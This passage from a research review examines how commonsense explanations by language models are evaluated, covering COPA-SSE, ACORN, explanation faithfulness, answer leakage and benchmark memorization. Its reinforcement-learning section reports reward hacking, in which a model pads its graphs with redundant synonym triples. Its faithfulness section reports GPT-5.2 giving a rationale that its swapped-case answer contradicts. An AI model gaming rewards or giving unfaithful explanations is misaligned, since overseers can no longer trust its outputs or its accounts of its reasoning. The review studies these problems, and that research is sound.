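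Newer studies found similar weaknesses. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of explanations of software failures with 24 explanations and 12 participants, models agreed well with people on causal criteria but less on whether an explanation was brief enough. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), larger models came closer to human ratings. But both people and models rated longer explanations higher (the correlations with word count were 0.46 and 0.51), so if this preference is a bias, replacing people with models won't remove it.

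The wording of the rater's task can matter more than the choice of rater. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of why someone's request was refused when there were several reasons for the refusal. An explanation counts as valid if fixing exactly what it names would get the request approved. Three language models gave 84 to 89% of the explanations four or five points out of five for the correctness of their reasons. These ratings hardly distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, ranking the valid one higher in only 56 to 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation can name a true reason and leave out another that matters just as much. When one of the models instead judged whether fixing the named facts would be enough, it ranked the valid explanation higher in 96% of comparisons. *ACORN* includes a similarly concrete question about which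 alternative an explanation supports. GPT-4o's correlation with the human majority was 0.84 on that question, compared with 0.76 on the overall star rating.

### Convincing but unfaithful explanations

R4C's formula and the ratings both evaluate an explanation's text without examining the model that wrote it, so they can't be used to distinguish a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience. A high F1 shows only that the system wrote what people would have written, although Inoue and colleagues presented R4C as a test of a system's internal reasoning.

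Models can also produce arguments for wrong answers. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 explain both alternatives of COPA questions. A program then translated each explanation into formal logic and checked whether the conclusion followed. Choosing an alternative by this check alone gave the correct answer only 51 to 55% of the time, because the models often wrote logically consistent explanations for the wrong alternative too. A model that had picked its answer because of the word "a" could therefore still write a logically consistent explanation for it.

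*ACORN*'s question about which alternative an explanation supports can reveal one kind of unfaithfulness. If a model chooses the hammer but its explanation supports the sock, the explanation can't be the reason for the choice. If the explanation also supports the hammer, it may or may not be faithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a more demanding test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. One of their tasks was to judge from a patient's profile whether the patient had heart disease. A second model saw the first model's answer and predicted what it would answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

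gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, the gains ranged from 11 to 37%, so the explanations contained information about the models' behavior. But much of that information did not depend on a model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with those of unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

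Depending on which model wrote them, about 5 to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to give the explanation a lower score.

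Written reasoning can be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), including Brassard and Inui, studied the internal states of language models solving small arithmetic problems, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. They trained simple classifiers to read the value of A from these states. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers succeeded 18% of the time before the model started writing its steps and 97% afterwards. The group could change the final answer by changing the model's internal representation of the written steps, but not by changing its representation of the original problem.

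A model can answer a COPA question without writing anything first, and even in arithmetic, models don't always depend on their written steps. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on school math problems. The model solved 89% with its own reasoning, 50% with none, and 43% when its reasoning was replaced with text from an unrelated problem. It also gave a wrong answer after 33 of 1,201 correct chains of reasoning, each of which would have deserved a good rating.

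## What happened when models used the explanations or learned to write them

At least two outside groups have used the explanations that Brassard and colleagues collected. Wold and colleagues gave them to a model to see how much they helped it answer the questions, and Han and colleagues trained models to write similar explanations.

### Giving BERT the explanations

Systems like QA-GNN depend on finding the right part of ConceptNet, but it was unclear how much they would gain from a perfectly relevant graph. Wold and colleagues estimated this using the highest-rated human explanation for each question. They trained BERT-base on COPA-SSE's 1,000 development questions, then used half of the 500 test questions for tuning and the other half for testing.

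They turned each graph into plain text and added it to the premise. If the explanation was "Cracked tile is sharp", for example, BERT would read the sentence about the cut foot, then the explanation, then one of the alternatives. It would do the same with the other alternative and pick the more likely sequence.

For comparison, the group produced graphs automatically in four ways:

- **Word matching** looked up the question's words in ConceptNet, searched for paths between them and kept the path closest in meaning to the question.
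- **Improved matching** also recognized phrases and different forms of a word.
- **Generation** used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained here to write a path between two concepts from the question. In one question, a man is ashamed of a scar and hides it with makeup. GPT-2 wrote that masking tape is used to hide a scar and that masking tape is a makeup.
- **Generation from human concepts** used the same model but gave it the first and last concepts of the human explanation.

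The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation over ten training runs, excluding any outliers. The group also tested the methods on ExplaGraphs, the dataset about debates.

| Graph added | COPA-SSE | ExplaGraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.05 ± 2.07 | 69.67 ± 3.36 |
| Word matching | 51.20 ± 2.08 | 66.46 ± 8.48 |
| Improved matching | 53.33 ± 1.80 | 70.03 ± 2.71 |
| Generation | 56.20 ± 8.39 | 73.55 ± 1.66 |
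| Generation from human concepts | 85.86 ± 0.75 | 70.57 ± 3.27 |
| Human explanation | 96.60 ± 0.28 | 80.28 ± 2.31 |

On COPA-SSE, matching lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points and left BERT barely better than guessing. Wold and colleagues describe the results of both matching methods as "within the standard deviation" of the results without a graph, which is true for ExplaGraphs but not for COPA-SSE.

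They suggest that the retrieved paths were noise that made training harder, and that ConceptNet may not contain the knowledge these questions need. Their search method may also have contributed. It looked for paths between the two alternatives, with the premise included on both sides. BERT saw the same path with each alternative, so the path would not necessarily favor the correct one. QA-GNN retrieves a separate graph for each candidate answer, so its retrieval may be less harmful.

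### Explanations that give away the answer

Wold and colleagues mainly concluded that relevant structured knowledge greatly improves accuracy, even with a small model and a simple way of adding the graph. But they suspected that COPA-SSE's writers had often copied phrases from the premise and the correct alternative, which would point BERT to the answer.

The explanations for the cut foot show how this could work. The alternatives are that the tile was cracked or that it was wet. "Cracked tile is sharp" shares two words with the first alternative and one with the second, so a program could choose correctly just by counting shared words, without using the fact that sharp things cut.

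Generating paths from human concepts raised accuracy by 30 points on COPA-SSE but didn't help on ExplaGraphs, which supports the suspicion. If a human explanation in COPA-SSE started with "cracked tiles", the generated path would too, so the text would contain the answer whatever GPT-2 wrote next. In ExplaGraphs the answer is "support" or "counter", which a writer can't give away just by copying a phrase.

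The 96.60% therefore can't be read as a measure of reasoning ability. Some of the gain may come from useful knowledge and some from hints about the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Avoiding copied words wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the writers knew the right answer and explained only that one. A system facing a new question wouldn't have such an explanation.

Wold and colleagues didn't test the model with the premise hidden, which would have given an estimate of the leakage. Rajani and colleagues ran this kind of test on CoS-E by hiding the questions.

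### Training a model to write explanations

Leakage is less of a concern if a model has to write the explanation itself. Han and colleagues gave their models a premise and two alternatives and trained them to output the letter of the answer followed by a set of triples. Their main model was the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained on the 1,000 development questions and tested on the 500 test questions, with the best-rated explanation for each question as the only reference.

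The model first learned by imitating the human answers and explanations. Han and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each output received two rewards:

- **A learned reward.** A second language model, LLaMA-7B, learned to score outputs from pairs consisting of a human reference and the first model's attempt at the same question. The training always treated the human version as better.
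- **A matching reward.** A formula measured how similar the output was to the human reference.

A model trained this way can drift into strange outputs that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. To prevent this, Han and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with:

objective = average of (learned reward + matching reward) − *β* × drift

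The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write a given explanation, that explanation contributes log 2, about 0.69. With *β* = 0.3, this lowers the reward by about 0.21 points.

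The group also tried giving each reward a weight of 0.5, which worked less well. Halving both rewards has the same effect on the objective as doubling *β*, so the worse result may just mean the penalty was too strong.

They evaluated the results with five metrics:

- **Answer accuracy** is the percentage of correct answers.
- **Triple F1** combines precision and recall for individual triples, counting only those that match a triple in the reference.
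- **Graph F1** counts only complete explanations that are identical to the reference.
- **Graph-BERTScore** gives partial credit. Like R4C's formula, it finds the best pairing of triples and calculates an F1, but it compares the triples using BERT's numerical representations of their words. It also served as the matching reward.
- **Graph edit distance** is the number of nodes and edges one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference, adjusted for size. Lower is better.

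| Model | Answers | Triple F1 | Graph F1 | Graph-BERTScore | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 3B, imitation | 95.4 | 1.73 | 8.39 | 69.25 | 20.00 |
| FLAN-T5 11B, imitation | 97.4 | 1.87 | 8.42 | 67.20 | 19.77 |
| FLAN-T5 11B, both rewards | 97.8 | 2.33 | 12.47 | 68.80 | 17.49 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 100.0 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 59.97 | 34.89 |
| GPT-4, six examples | 99.8 | 2.19 | 0.00 | 62.41 | 31.36 |

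Reinforcement learning improved the 11-billion-parameter model on every metric, but mostly by small amounts. The smaller model still had a higher Graph-BERTScore after imitation alone.

The two exact-match scores are also hard to reconcile. A graph F1 of 8.42 suggests that about 42 of the 500 explanations match their references exactly, and each of those must contain at least one matching triple. With about two triples per explanation, the triple F1 should then be at least 4, but it is 1.87. Han and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The rise in graph F1 from 8.42 to 12.47 probably shows that the outputs became more like the references, but the scores may not be reliable counts of identical explanations.

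It is also unclear whether people would find the new explanations better, because the human evaluation used ExplaGraphs rather than COPA-SSE. Two assessors ranked three graphs for each of 100 debates. The average rank was 1.94 for the human graphs, 1.98 for the model with reinforcement learning and 2.08 for the one without, and the assessors agreed only slightly. The human graph came last in 75 of the 200 rankings, more often than either model's. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the learned reward, that the human version is always better. The assumption is also risky for COPA-SSE, where even the best explanation is sometimes poor.

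The analysis of reward hacking also used ExplaGraphs. With *β* = 0.1, the model padded its graphs. In one case, it added that cosmetic surgery is a synonym of plastic surgery, and then added the reverse. With *β* = 1.0, it hardly differed from the initial model.

FLAN-T5 generates text from left to right, and these models output the answer letter before the triples, so even a good explanation would not have helped them produce the answer.

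### Why GPT-4 matched no explanation

GPT-4 answered all 500 questions correctly after seeing two examples, yet none of its explanations matched the reference. Either GPT-4 explained its answers badly, or the scoring was too strict.

Most of the evidence suggests that GPT-4 did poorly because of how its output was scored. To count as a match, its explanation had to reproduce one worker's choice of facts, wording and relations. In the example of the man who missed his dentist appointment, a model would fail if it used IsA, even though IsA is more accurate than the worker's HasProperty.

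GPT-4 also had less information about the format. FLAN-T5 learned from 1,000 questions, while GPT-4 saw two or six examples and no list of the allowed relations. Han and colleagues did provide such a list in some of their ExplaGraphs tests. When the prompt included two examples, adding the list raised the share of GPT-4's graphs that followed that dataset's structural rules from 6.5% to 19.6%.

The other metrics suggest that GPT-4's explanations weren't completely different from the references. With six examples, its triple F1 was higher than FLAN-T5's after imitation. Its large edit distance may mean that its explanations were longer or shorter than the references. An otherwise perfect explanation with one extra triple also doesn't count as a match. In the ratings that Brassard and colleagues collected for *ACORN*, people strongly preferred prose explanations from the older GPT-3.5 to those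 in COPA-SSE, which also makes it less likely that GPT-4 explained poorly.

None of this proves that GPT-4's triples were good, because nobody rated them. Researchers could use COPA-SSE to check how strict the scoring is by taking a second well-rated explanation for each question and scoring it against the first. If people's explanations rarely match exactly either, GPT-4's score of zero is weak evidence that its triples were bad.

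### Near-perfect answers and memorized questions

COPA questions also no longer distinguish between strong models, now that GPT-4 has a perfect score. The questions have been public since 2011, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training. COPA-SSE may have made this more likely by putting explanations of the correct answers to all 500 test questions online. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that *WinoGrande*, another test of common sense, was less exposed because its creators kept the test answers private.

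In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on CausalProbe, a set of questions based on news articles published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA but 69.2% on the hard version of CausalProbe, and GPT-3.5 fell from 94.8% to 67.1%. The group concluded that the models relied mainly on causal knowledge from their training data and could not reason about new situations.

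The drop is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because the tests differ in more than age. GPT-3.5 wrote the CausalProbe questions, which are about news events, and made up false causes and effects for the hard version. Claude scored 75.8% on an easier version based on the same articles, so how the questions were written also affects scores. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet, a test from 2024, than on e-CARE, whose source text dates from 2020 or earlier. If newer text were the main difficulty, they should have done worse on CausalNet.

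Chi and colleagues also tried to detect training text directly, using the 10% of words to which a model assigned the lowest probability. In Llama 3 8B, the average negative log-likelihood of these words was 16.64 for COPA and 9.70 for the hard CausalProbe questions. A higher value means that the words are less probable, and training text should contain fewer improbable words, so these results suggest that COPA was less familiar to the model than CausalProbe. Chi and colleagues instead took CausalProbe's lower value to mean that it was newer to the model. COPA's very short sentences also make the comparison unreliable.

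*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found more direct evidence of memorization on another test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge. One experiment hid a wrong option and asked the model to reconstruct it. Six models did this well enough to suggest memorization on an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions. That figure includes partial matches, though, and a model can sometimes guess part of a wrong option without having seen it. The method could suit COPA, since it would be hard to guess, without having seen the question, that the wrong cause offered for a broken toe is a hole in a sock.

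Another common check is whether a model prefers a question's original wording to paraphrases. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tried this on descriptions of places, with four possible wordings for each. GPT-6 Luna gave the original the highest probability for 47.2% of the published descriptions, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate was the same for unpublished descriptions, so publication can't explain the preference.

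A model may have trained on a question even if it can't reproduce it. The survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reports that word-for-word memorization usually requires repeated exposure and is easier to detect in larger models and with longer prompts. COPA's short questions provide little text to prompt with. It is therefore unclear how much memorization contributes to the near-perfect scores. A better test would use new, unpublished questions written by people under COPA's original rules, so that they differ from the original questions only in being new.

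### Testing the explanation instead of the answer

Another response is to drop the alternatives and ask for an explanation directly. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, did this with 15,000 questions about real people, places and events, such as why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to visit the United Kingdom. They cite COPA-SSE as a variant of COPA but don't use its data. They based their questions on general rules from three other datasets. GPT-5.1 expanded these rules, and people checked them.

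Each question can have several correct answers. For Barley, they include her German citizenship, British citizenship and diplomatic status. Having several references reduces the problem of matching a single person's explanation, and there is no marked alternative to copy from.

The results also raise doubts about Graph-BERTScore as a reward. On questions about less well-known subjects, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest BERTScore, 0.375, but GPT-4o judged only 44% of its answers correct. OpenAI's o3 had a lower BERTScore, 0.289, but 68% of its answers were judged correct. So a model that learns to write more like the references may not learn to explain better. Stronger models now exist, but that doesn't fix the weakness in the metric.

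Researchers also still need to find out whether an explanation affects a model's answer for the right reasons. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B drew a diagram of possible causal links between variables, then used it to answer a question. The researchers tested whether the answer depended on the diagram by replacing a correct diagram with a different valid one. Giving the model correct diagrams in place of its own raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%. Most of its errors had come from failing to produce a diagram, not from misreading one.

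COPA-SSE's mirrored questions would allow a similar test. The shadow question and its mirrored version about a well-groomed garden have the same alternatives, a rising sun and cut grass. Researchers could give a model the shadow question with the explanation written for the garden question. If the model picks the cut grass, it is following the explanation's wording even though cutting grass doesn't cast a shadow, whereas if it still picks the rising sun, it has taken the premise into account.
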